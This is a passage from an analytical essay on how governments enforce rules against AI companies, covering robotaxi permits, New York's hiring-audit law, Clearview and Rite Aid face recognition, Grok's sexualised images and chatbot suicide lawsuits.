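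Cruise's behaviour clearly contributed. If it had shown regulators the whole video, it might have kept its permits, and an owner with fewer losses might have waited to get them back. Yet Waymo's experience suggests that Cruise's lack of candour does not explain how quickly the DMV acted. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit within a week, even though Waymo reports crashes promptly and without redactions, according to Changing Lanes, and claims 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over its first 170.7 million driverless miles.

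According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, but most of the known violations came after the software fix, and NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for driving into closed freeway lanes and construction zones. It paused its freeway service in May and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

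On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will keep the ban in place "until Waymo demonstrates to the Department that it has taken effective corrective actions." Under a recall, by contrast, Waymo itself had decided in July that the cars were ready to return. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

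The DMV quickly stopped both Cruise and Waymo, which are very different companies, so the permit is the most likely explanation for the contrast with Tesla. The absence of a driver also matters, because nobody can blame the passenger when a robotaxi enters a construction zone. With Autopilot, NHTSA had to reconstruct how long a hazard had been visible before it could fault the system.

The influence of politics is harder to isolate. A year before the ban, the DMV had allowed Waymo to operate across the whole Bay Area and most of Southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports, so it is not simply hostile to robotaxis. Federal investigations did not depend on which party held the White House either, since NHTSA opened the Autopilot case under President Biden and escalated the FSD case under President Trump. Politics probably has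 more influence on what a permit requires, and a permit with easy conditions leaves a regulator much less to enforce. Texas's permit system, which took full effect in May 2026, requires insurance, a recording device and a plan for dealing with emergency crews, among other things. Tesla's Cybercabs entered service there a few months later.

Congress could weaken the states' position. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced on 5 February 2026, would forbid states to "prohibit in whole or in part" the manufacture, sale or introduction of automated driving systems, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). Courts would have to decide whether those words cover a freeway ban like California's. The bill would also give companies up to 30 days to report a crash and stop states from demanding crash data that already goes to a federal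 database. An earlier draft, described in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, would have replaced NHTSA's standing order with that database.

For driverless trucks, the BUILD America 250 Act would instead give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then have to present a documented "safety case" that a truck drives at least as safely as a human. They would still certify their own vehicles, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026), although the headline suggests that the full House passed it. The administration is also drafting rules on how automated vehicles should behave on the road, as Claims Journal's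 *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports.

### What Cummings and Lambert infer from Tesla

Cummings blames the slow progress partly on industry pressure and partly on ignorance. She says federal and state transport departments do not have enough people who understand the technology, and that the same is true for other types of AI and at agencies such as the Department of Defense. She thinks governments could easily recruit such people with better pay, placements in university labs and scholarships for students who agree to work in government.

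The Autopilot investigation fits Cummings's diagnosis poorly. NHTSA's staff analysed video and data logs from hundreds of crashes, tested rival systems and identified a specific design flaw. But Cummings joined the agency as a senior adviser in late 2021, so the case may instead show what an agency can do once it has hired the right people. The weak recall fits her argument better, but an agency that fully understood the flaw could still have settled for a mild remedy to avoid a long fight with Tesla.

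Permits reduce regulators' need for expertise but don't remove it. The DMV did not have to find the bug in Waymo's software before it closed the freeways to Waymo, because Waymo has to prove that the problem is fixed. Officials will still have to judge that proof, and Waymo's previous fix lasted only a few months. Changing Lanes proposes a simpler test: a state would issue permits only to companies that accept full liability for what their cars do. An official with no engineering training can check whether a company has agreed to that. The usual objection is that small companies might not find insurance on those terms.

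Her claim that the same weakness affects other AI is plausible for hiring, since every agency competes with the same technology companies for staff. It is less convincing for skills. Shladover stresses the differences between driving software and language models, and argues that cars need to be much more reliable.

In Interconnects, Lambert objects that no regulator decides which crashes count as Autopilot's, and asks what happens if a driver notices a mistake, takes over and crashes anyway. He wants the Federal Trade Commission to sue Tesla over the name "Autopilot" and federal rules to define how companies report such incidents. NHTSA later partly addressed these concerns. Its review included 111 crashes in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, and in 43 of the 55 it studied closely, the car crashed less than five seconds later. The agency also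 criticised the name, which may lead drivers to trust the system too much.

Lambert thinks controls on model size look absurd beside Autopilot. This is a judgement about priorities, since he thinks regulators should deal with harms from how people use a technology before they address speculative capabilities. To support the precondition claim, he would have to show that the obstacles that held NHTSA back would also stop an agency from enforcing limits on training. Some of them, such as dependence on the company's own data, might. But counting the computation in a training run may well be easier than judging whether a driver was paying attention.

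### Whether enforcement changed anything

Several changes in companies' conduct could support a less gloomy view of the Tesla story. Tesla altered the software in two million cars. In April 2026 NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners call a parked car by phone, after Tesla improved the feature's ability to detect obstacles and blocked cameras. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* notes that the incidents were mostly low-speed bumps with no reported injuries. Waymo stopped using freeways in every market, even though the California DMV's authority ends at the state line (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Cruise thoroughly reviewed its safety culture after losing its permits.

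These examples show that American governments can make AI companies do some things, but some of them are much stronger evidence than others. It is easy to confirm that Waymo's driverless cars have left the freeways, but much harder to confirm that a software update makes a driver more attentive or a robotaxi stop for a school bus. In both of those cases, NHTSA had enough doubts to reopen the question. The Benavides verdict is weaker evidence still, because Tesla is contesting it and any change in the company's behaviour since then could equally be a response to the federal investigations.

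From this record, a frontier developer might expect years of correspondence and an inexpensive repair if a new law only let an agency investigate after something had gone wrong, as NHTSA does. If the law let the agency withdraw permission to operate, Cruise and Waymo would be the closer precedents, and the developer could expect to lose access to its market within weeks.

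## Hiring software and face recognition

NHTSA's investigators could start from crashes, but when hiring software rejects an applicant, often nobody outside the company knows that software was involved. New York City tried to fix this by making employers publish audits of their tools. European regulators, by contrast, knew what Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition, was doing with photographs of their residents, but couldn't make it pay fines.

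### What New York asks of employers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law came into force in July 2023 after two delays.

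The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward, and the impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is

(170 ÷ 390) ÷ (412 ÷ 797) ≈ 0.84

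American discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves further investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.5 as long as the employer publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure could help someone bring a case under them.

The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

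### Why silence proves nothing

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose two employers buy the same program to score applicants. The first weights the score at 40 per cent and the interview and work sample at 30 per cent each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the interview at 40 per cent and the score at 30 per cent, so it needs no audit as long as it never lets the score overrule the other criteria. Applicants see the same form at both companies. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to report its decision to anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered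 discretion".

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could learn under these rules. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes per employer. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 had published both.

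These low counts do not give a compliance rate, because outsiders don't know how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 audit reports would mean 90 per cent compliance if it covered 20 employers, but 9 per cent if it covered 200. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it. An employer with nothing on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have commissioned an audit and not published it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

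The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer emails afterwards. That could explain some of the missing notices, but not the missing audit reports, which employers are supposed to post on their websites.

Some employers seem to hide bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the 0.8 mark, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

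An employer with a poor ratio has a financial reason not to disclose it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. In Becker's comparison, the gain from a breach includes not giving plaintiffs evidence for such a case.

The law did change some employers' behavior. One employer told the researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others also drew back, even without enforcement. This may have spared some applicants a biased tool, but cautious employers are the most likely to react this way, and they may not be those with the worst software.

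### The Comptroller's audit and a new commissioner

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. It mostly waited for complaints, and in June 2025 it told the City Council that it was taking an "education-first approach". The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and found that it had received two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026).

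Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about, and those who tried to complain might not have reached DCWP. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

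DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt note that the 32 names came from lists of companies that had already published audits. The department's review therefore left out employers that hadn't published any.

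Null compliance can't excuse this result, because the documents were public. DCWP could have used its formal workbook for such reviews and asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for help, but according to the audit it did neither. The Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective".

It is less clear how far DCWP could have pursued the silent employers. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's office thinks it does. The text of the law favours the Comptroller, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation without requiring a complaint first. But the right to sue does not by itself let the city demand an employer's records beforehand, and an investigator would need those records to find out how much weight a score carries.

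DCWP accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to fully investigate the possible breaches the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because a department that waits for complaints about software people can't see would lack that evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

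Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given DCWP more money and staff, and the agency has a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, took over DCWP in early 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. DCWP and two other city agencies have issued a statement of enforcement policy on AI, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The council has also passed the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated tools affect employees, and a pending bill would create an AI office with an online complaint portal.

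More staff and a working portal would help with the failures the Comptroller identified, but employers would still decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers them. The proposed POWER Act might do more about that, because it would let workers and non-profit groups sue over unlawful business practices in the city. If such suits could cover hiring tools, a court could make an employer show how it uses the tools' scores.

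The studies of paper mills and workplaces left open whether a reputation can move from one agency to another, and Levine's arrival offers some evidence. WilmerHale, a law firm, warns its clients to expect aggressive enforcement from DCWP, largely because of what Levine did at the FTC, and advises them to list their automated hiring tools. So at least some corporate lawyers use an official's record at one agency to predict his conduct at the next. Law firms have a commercial interest in alarming their clients, however, and it is not yet clear how many employers will follow the advice. If companies do judge regulators this way, a frontier AI regulator could acquire a reputation quickly by hiring a leader with a record of aggressive enforcement.

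### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview's programs collect photographs of faces from websites and social media. A client, typically a police force, uploads someone's picture and gets back matching images with links to where they came from. The people in the photographs haven't agreed to this, and European data protection authorities have been ruling against the company since 2021.

PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* reports that by October 2025 Clearview had ignored several European fines totalling about €100 million and kept operating. In Britain, however, it went to court after the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, fined it £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its collection of images of UK residents. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025)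 and 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* describe what has happened since.

| Date | Decision | Effect on the £7.5 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | The ICO fines Clearview | Clearview appeals |
| October 2023 | The First-tier Tribunal rules that the ICO had no jurisdiction | The fine falls |
| October 2025 | The Upper Tribunal rules that the ICO did have jurisdiction | The fine is possible again |
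| December 2025 | The Upper Tribunal lets Clearview go to the Court of Appeal | Still unresolved |

The First-tier Tribunal accepted that data protection law could reach a company outside the country, but held that the law did not cover Clearview's kind of activities. The Upper Tribunal sided with the ICO on three of its four grounds, but its ruling settled only whether the ICO may act. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains that the lower tribunal still had to consider Clearview's challenge to the substance of the ICO's decision. More than three years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing about the ICO's authority, the second step of the enforcement chain.

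Even if the ICO finally wins, it might not collect any money. When a domestic company refuses to pay a fine, the authorities can ask a court to freeze its bank account, seize its property or redirect payments from its customers, but only if these are within the court's reach. According to DAC Beachcroft, Clearview has no presence in the UK and no British police clients, so a British court may have nothing to take. The ICO could try an American court, but courts traditionally decline to collect penalties for foreign governments. An order to delete photographs is also hard to enforce if the computers that store them are abroad.

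European regulators could therefore double Clearview's fines with little effect, because the company has little reason to expect anyone to collect them. The fines may still keep Clearview out of the European market, where a local office or large customer would give the authorities something to seize, but that helps the people in its database only modestly.

The privacy group noyb has also tried to hold Clearview AI's managers responsible. On 28 October 2025 it filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. According to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), noyb says executives could face personal liability and even jail. Targeting executives is sensible, because they may want to travel to Europe even if the company keeps no money there. But PPC Land's headline overstates what has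 happened, because a complaint is only a request to prosecutors, who alone can bring charges.

### Why the FTC succeeded with Rite Aid

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The system compared customers with a database of past troublemakers. Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid’s ‘Reckless’ Use* (2023) reports that, according to the FTC's complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches between 2012 and 2020. Employees then accused innocent people of wrongdoing. The FTC said the false matches particularly affected women and people of colour.

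On 19 December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years (*Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition*, 2023). According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the company must set up a programme to monitor the risks before later using such a system for certain purposes.

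The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair business practices in general. It therefore needed no new AI law, and Rite Aid could not avoid the rule by classifying its software differently. The agency could also accuse the company of violating a 2010 data security order, which the settlement covered too (Fortune, 2023). Shoppers wrongly accused of theft know that something has happened to them, unlike most job applicants marked down by a program. Because Rite Aid was an American company, the FTC could sue it in federal court in Pennsylvania, as Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) describes.

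Choosing a ban instead of a fine also helped. Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months before the settlement, so a large fine might have cost its creditors more than its managers. A ban works even on a company with no money, as long as it still has shops where inspectors or customers could notice the cameras.

This was a success, though a late one. Rite Aid rejected the FTC's account and said it had only run a pilot in a limited number of shops. According to Supermarket News, it also said it had dropped the technology more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. If so, the order kept Rite Aid from resuming the practice but didn't end it, and it came too late for the customers whom staff had already accused. Other retailers may have learned from the order, but nobody has measured that effect as Johnson did for workplace safety.

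### Which of these weaknesses frontier developers share

Most frontier developers earn money in the countries that want to regulate them, so a regulator there could collect a fine or threaten their sales. A developer that has no office or paying customers in a country, but releases its model for anyone to download, would be in much the same position there as Clearview is in Britain. Europe's failure to collect from Clearview is therefore rather good evidence about how European regulators would fare against a company without a large European business, but poor evidence about companies that have one.

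The weakness behind Local Law 144 is more likely to recur with frontier developers, because they also decide much of what outsiders learn. A developer required to report serious safety incidents usually has to judge first whether an event was serious enough. A year without reports could then mean that there were no incidents or that the company classified every incident as minor. A developer might also put off a test if a bad result would require it to delay a model, just as an employer may prefer not to know its impact ratio.

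Regulators have a better chance of dealing with this problem for frontier AI than New York has with hiring software. DCWP would have to question thousands of employers to find out which ones use covered tools, whereas a frontier regulator could question every developer it knows of. Legislators could also require each company to file a signed statement at regular intervals, even if it has nothing to report or thinks the rule doesn't apply, and to give its reasons. A company that didn't file would then be in breach whatever the truth about its systems, and a false statement would give investigators a specific claim to disprove. New York could require the same for hiring tools.

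The worst result in the Comptroller's audit was that DCWP missed possible breaches in documents it had already reviewed. Better drafting would not have prevented this, because an impact ratio is simple division and the rules spell out what a report must contain. A developer's account of how it tested a model for dangerous capabilities is much harder to check, because there is no such formula and the regulator may have to judge whether the tests were any good. Hiring specialists would help, but DCWP did not use the experts it already had access to, so a frontier regulator would also need a procedure that requires its staff to consult its experts.

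## Chatbots and image generators made by frontier developers

Clearview and Rite Aid do not train frontier models, so a regulator's dealings with them are only indirect evidence of how it would fare against a company that does. xAI and OpenAI offer more direct evidence, because they train frontier models and people have accused their chatbots of serious harm. The largest such case is Grok's sexualised images, which regulators have had almost a year to act on.

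### How many images Grok made

On 29 December 2025 Musk's social media platform X launched a feature that let users edit photographs by sending Grok a short request. Many users asked it to undress people. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

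The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images on X in the first 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made and used AI to help classify them. It counted 12,995 (65 per cent) as sexualised, of which 101 appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the images, that gives an estimated 23,000 sexualised images appearing to show children.

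If the sample was random, the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, and mistakes about people's ages could put it outside that range. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the central estimate as a minimum by writing of "at least 23,000" such images. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH didn't examine the prompts or original photographs, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the three million images may therefore show consenting adults.

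A more cautious review by The New York Times (2026) found that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The review covered nine days and left out men and children, which partly explains why its figure is lower. Even 1.8 million posts are far too many for a regulator to deal with one at a time.

### Investigations, penalties and changed conduct

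Governments reacted within days, but most of the formal cases were still open in late 2026.

| Authority | Steps over Grok's images | Penalty | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Formal investigation of X from 12 January | None by mid-October | X improved its age checks; xAI restricted Grok's separate app and website |
| European Commission | Order to preserve documents, then an investigation of X | None by 3 December | None clearly due to the investigation |
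| France | Search of X's Paris offices in February; judicial investigation from May | None by May | None reported |
| California | Cease-and-desist letter and investigation | None reported | Hard to separate from other pressure |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Bans on Grok | Loss of access while the bans lasted | New safeguards, after which some bans ended |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits in late November | Undecided | Too early to tell |

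Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers to withdraw from a platform or internet providers to block it. Yet Ofcom said in an update on 14 October that it was still deciding whether X had broken the law. If it concludes that X has, it must issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine.

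Ofcom did get X and xAI to make changes. It found that accounts without proof of age could still reach some pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. It also persuaded xAI to stop people using the standalone Grok service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes, although a gap in the Act prevented Ofcom from investigating the creation of illegal images there. Later, xAI blocked pornographic image generation for British internet addresses and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

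Ofcom in effect reached the last step of the enforcement chain without completing the earlier ones. X faced a possible fine of a tenth of its revenue and several angry governments, so xAI may have thought it prudent to cooperate even where Ofcom had no power. xAI also gave up little, since a filter for one country leaves the product on sale everywhere else. A developer would probably resist much more if Ofcom asked it to withhold a frontier model.

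Ofcom's willingness to fine a large company over AI is still untested. By January, it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including penalties against a nudification site (a service that undresses people in photographs) for poor age checks, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). Small sites like that one have less reason than X to fight a fine to influence later cases. X, Meta and TikTok challenged Ofcom's demand for data on content moderation, but the High Court dismissed their challenge on 30 October, according to The Indian Express' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against UK watchdog*. The ruling did not concern Grok, but it makes it harder for a large company to refuse Ofcom evidence.

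The European Commission ordered X in January to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X had discretion over whether to report on Grok, much as New York's employers do over whether the audit law covers their software, but the Commission at least knows that X uses Grok.

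In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA's transparency rules. X has since agreed to improve its advertising database and researchers' access to data (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). The US government has joined the legal challenge to the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*), which may make the Commission more cautious over Grok. The EU has nonetheless added a ban on AI nudification tools, which took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones.

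French prosecutors began investigating X's algorithms in January 2025 and later widened the case to include Grok's sexual images and Holocaust denial. NDTV's *French Prosecutors Seek Charges Against Elon Musk's X Over Child Abuse Content* reports that Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, failed to attend voluntary interviews in April. In May prosecutors asked investigating judges to place both of them and the companies under formal investigation. If Musk and Yaccarino fail to appear again, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The US Justice Department has reportedly refused to help, according to Biometric Update's *French prosecutors open probe into X, xAI over deepfakes*. Unlike Clearview in Britain, X has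 offices in Paris that the police could search.

Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster and banned Grok outright. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), a machine-generated entry in an incident database, records that the company added safety measures to get some bans lifted, but does not specify which. If that is right, the bans worked much like California's freeway ban on Waymo.

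In the United States, 35 state and territorial attorneys general signed a joint letter to xAI in January, according to the USVI Department of Justice's *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI* (2026). Ten months later, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. By then, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence, and individuals had already brought more than a dozen suits. The company has also sued Minnesota's attorney general to block a state law with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, according to Gantert's *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

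xAI's curbs did not end the problem either. Reuters found in early February that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users warned that the people shown did not consent, and Biometric Update mentions similar reports from April. In January xAI had promised to block images of people in revealing clothing, but only "where it's illegal". Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* explains that country-by-country blocking is a weak remedy because someone abroad can make a fake picture of a British woman and send it to Britain within minutes.

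### What Branch and Miotti infer from Grok

J.B. Branch, who works on tech accountability at the campaign group Public Citizen, argues in the Taipei Times that governments had plenty of warning about Grok. Poland asked the EU to investigate it in July 2025, and in October more than 20 civic groups asked the US government not to deploy it in federal agencies. Branch thinks officials ignored such concerns because they wanted good relations with xAI and Musk. He wants at least a formal investigation, a suspension of Grok and meaningful penalties, so that companies don't conclude that enforcement is negotiable.

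Governments have met part of this standard. They opened investigations quickly, and Malaysia and Indonesia suspended the service, but the main Western regulators have yet to punish anyone over the images. Ofcom, the Commission and the French judges still have open cases, so a developer would be unwise to assume it will go unpunished. But it could reasonably conclude that any penalty will take more than a year. A company racing to release a model before its rivals may treat a fine that arrives two years later as just another cost of the release.

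It is less clear how far other developers apply the lesson to themselves, because Musk's political connections are unusual and a company without them might expect harsher treatment. Branch's argument is therefore strongest for xAI, which has seen how regulators handle its own breach and would face some of the same officials over its frontier models. The Commission, for example, enforces both the DSA and the EU's duties on general-purpose models.

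Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony published by openparliament.ca that even the creators of general-purpose systems like Grok do not fully understand or control them. He thinks the same problem will recur as companies make their models more capable, up to and including superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He wants existing law and liability to deal with current harms, and doesn't think governments must choose between addressing those harms and addressing future risks.

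Branch's argument would fail if regulators punished xAI promptly, but Miotti's wouldn't, because a fine doesn't make a model easier to control. There is, however, quite a lot of evidence that xAI could have prevented the images and chose not to, which counts against Miotti's argument. The company advertised a "spicy mode" and announced restrictions within about two weeks of the feature's launch. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and concludes that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them.

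The company's own defence supports Miotti's claim more. According to Gantert, the company says that it screens every prompt and every finished image, and that people who made illegal pictures deliberately worked around its safeguards. If that is true, a developer tried to stop one obvious kind of output and could not do so reliably. The images Reuters obtained in February are equally consistent with this account and with a half-hearted effort. Grok mainly shows what happens when a company makes little effort, so better evidence for Miotti's claim would be a developer with strong safeguards and a large safety team that still could not prevent this kind of misuse.

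### The chatbot suicide cases

Lawsuits over suicide raise a different question of control, because the harm can build up over months of private conversation. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long exchanges with an invented personality on the chatbot service Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the words were speech, and let most of the claims proceed.

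The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character Technologies had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The lawsuit was probably one reason for the ban, but politicians and other families were also pressuring the company.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a frontier developer's main product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make matters worse elsewhere in the conversation. OpenAI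 introduced parental controls a month after the parents sued.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots that children use. The FTC was using its power to study an industry and did not accuse any of the companies of a breach. The orders may be useful for frontier governance because they make developers describe their internal testing to a public authority. Whether that information reaches the officials who handle frontier models depends on how well the agencies share it.

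### Why generated output may be treated differently

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects an online service from liability for information that someone else provides. If someone posts a defamatory message on X, the victim can sue the poster but usually not X. A chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model, so a court could decide that the company created it, at least in part, and that the protection does not apply. Developers can argue that the user asked for the output and sometimes supplied the photograph. This argument is stronger when the request is more detailed, and weakest when the model adds something the user didn't ask for. The proposed class action in California alleges that Grok did this by returning topless images to people who had not requested nudity.

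Plaintiffs can also avoid the question by suing over the product's design or the company's promises. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Virginia and Oregon accuse Grok's makers of misleading consumers about safety, so their cases centre on the companies' own statements. But *Garcia* ended in a settlement, so no appeal court will review Conway's ruling.

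In Britain, by contrast, the Online Safety Act treats an AI-generated picture shared on a social network like any other content a user posts, according to Mondaq. X therefore has the same duties over Grok pictures posted there as over ordinary photographs. But the Act doesn't cover chatbots that talk to only one user at a time, don't search the web and can't produce pornography. Because it was built around sharing, it is poorly suited to chatbot conversations like Adam Raine's, in which nothing is posted for others to see.

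Just Security's article on content and capability suggests that regulators who treat Grok's image-making as a product defect could treat other capabilities the same way, such as writing malware or giving instructions for dangerous substances. A legal argument that succeeded over sexual images could then apply directly to a frontier hazard. But courts usually won't hear a product liability case until someone has been injured, which is too late if the injury comes from the release of a biological weapon.

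### Whether the two kinds of safety go together

A regulator could treat a company's poor handling of present harms as a warning that it is careless with frontier risks, if the two tend to occur together. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asks outside experts to grade AI developers for its *AI Safety Index*. The December 2025 edition appeared weeks before Grok's editing feature, so the scandal cannot have lowered xAI's grade. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. Meta and three Chinese companies also received grades in the D range.

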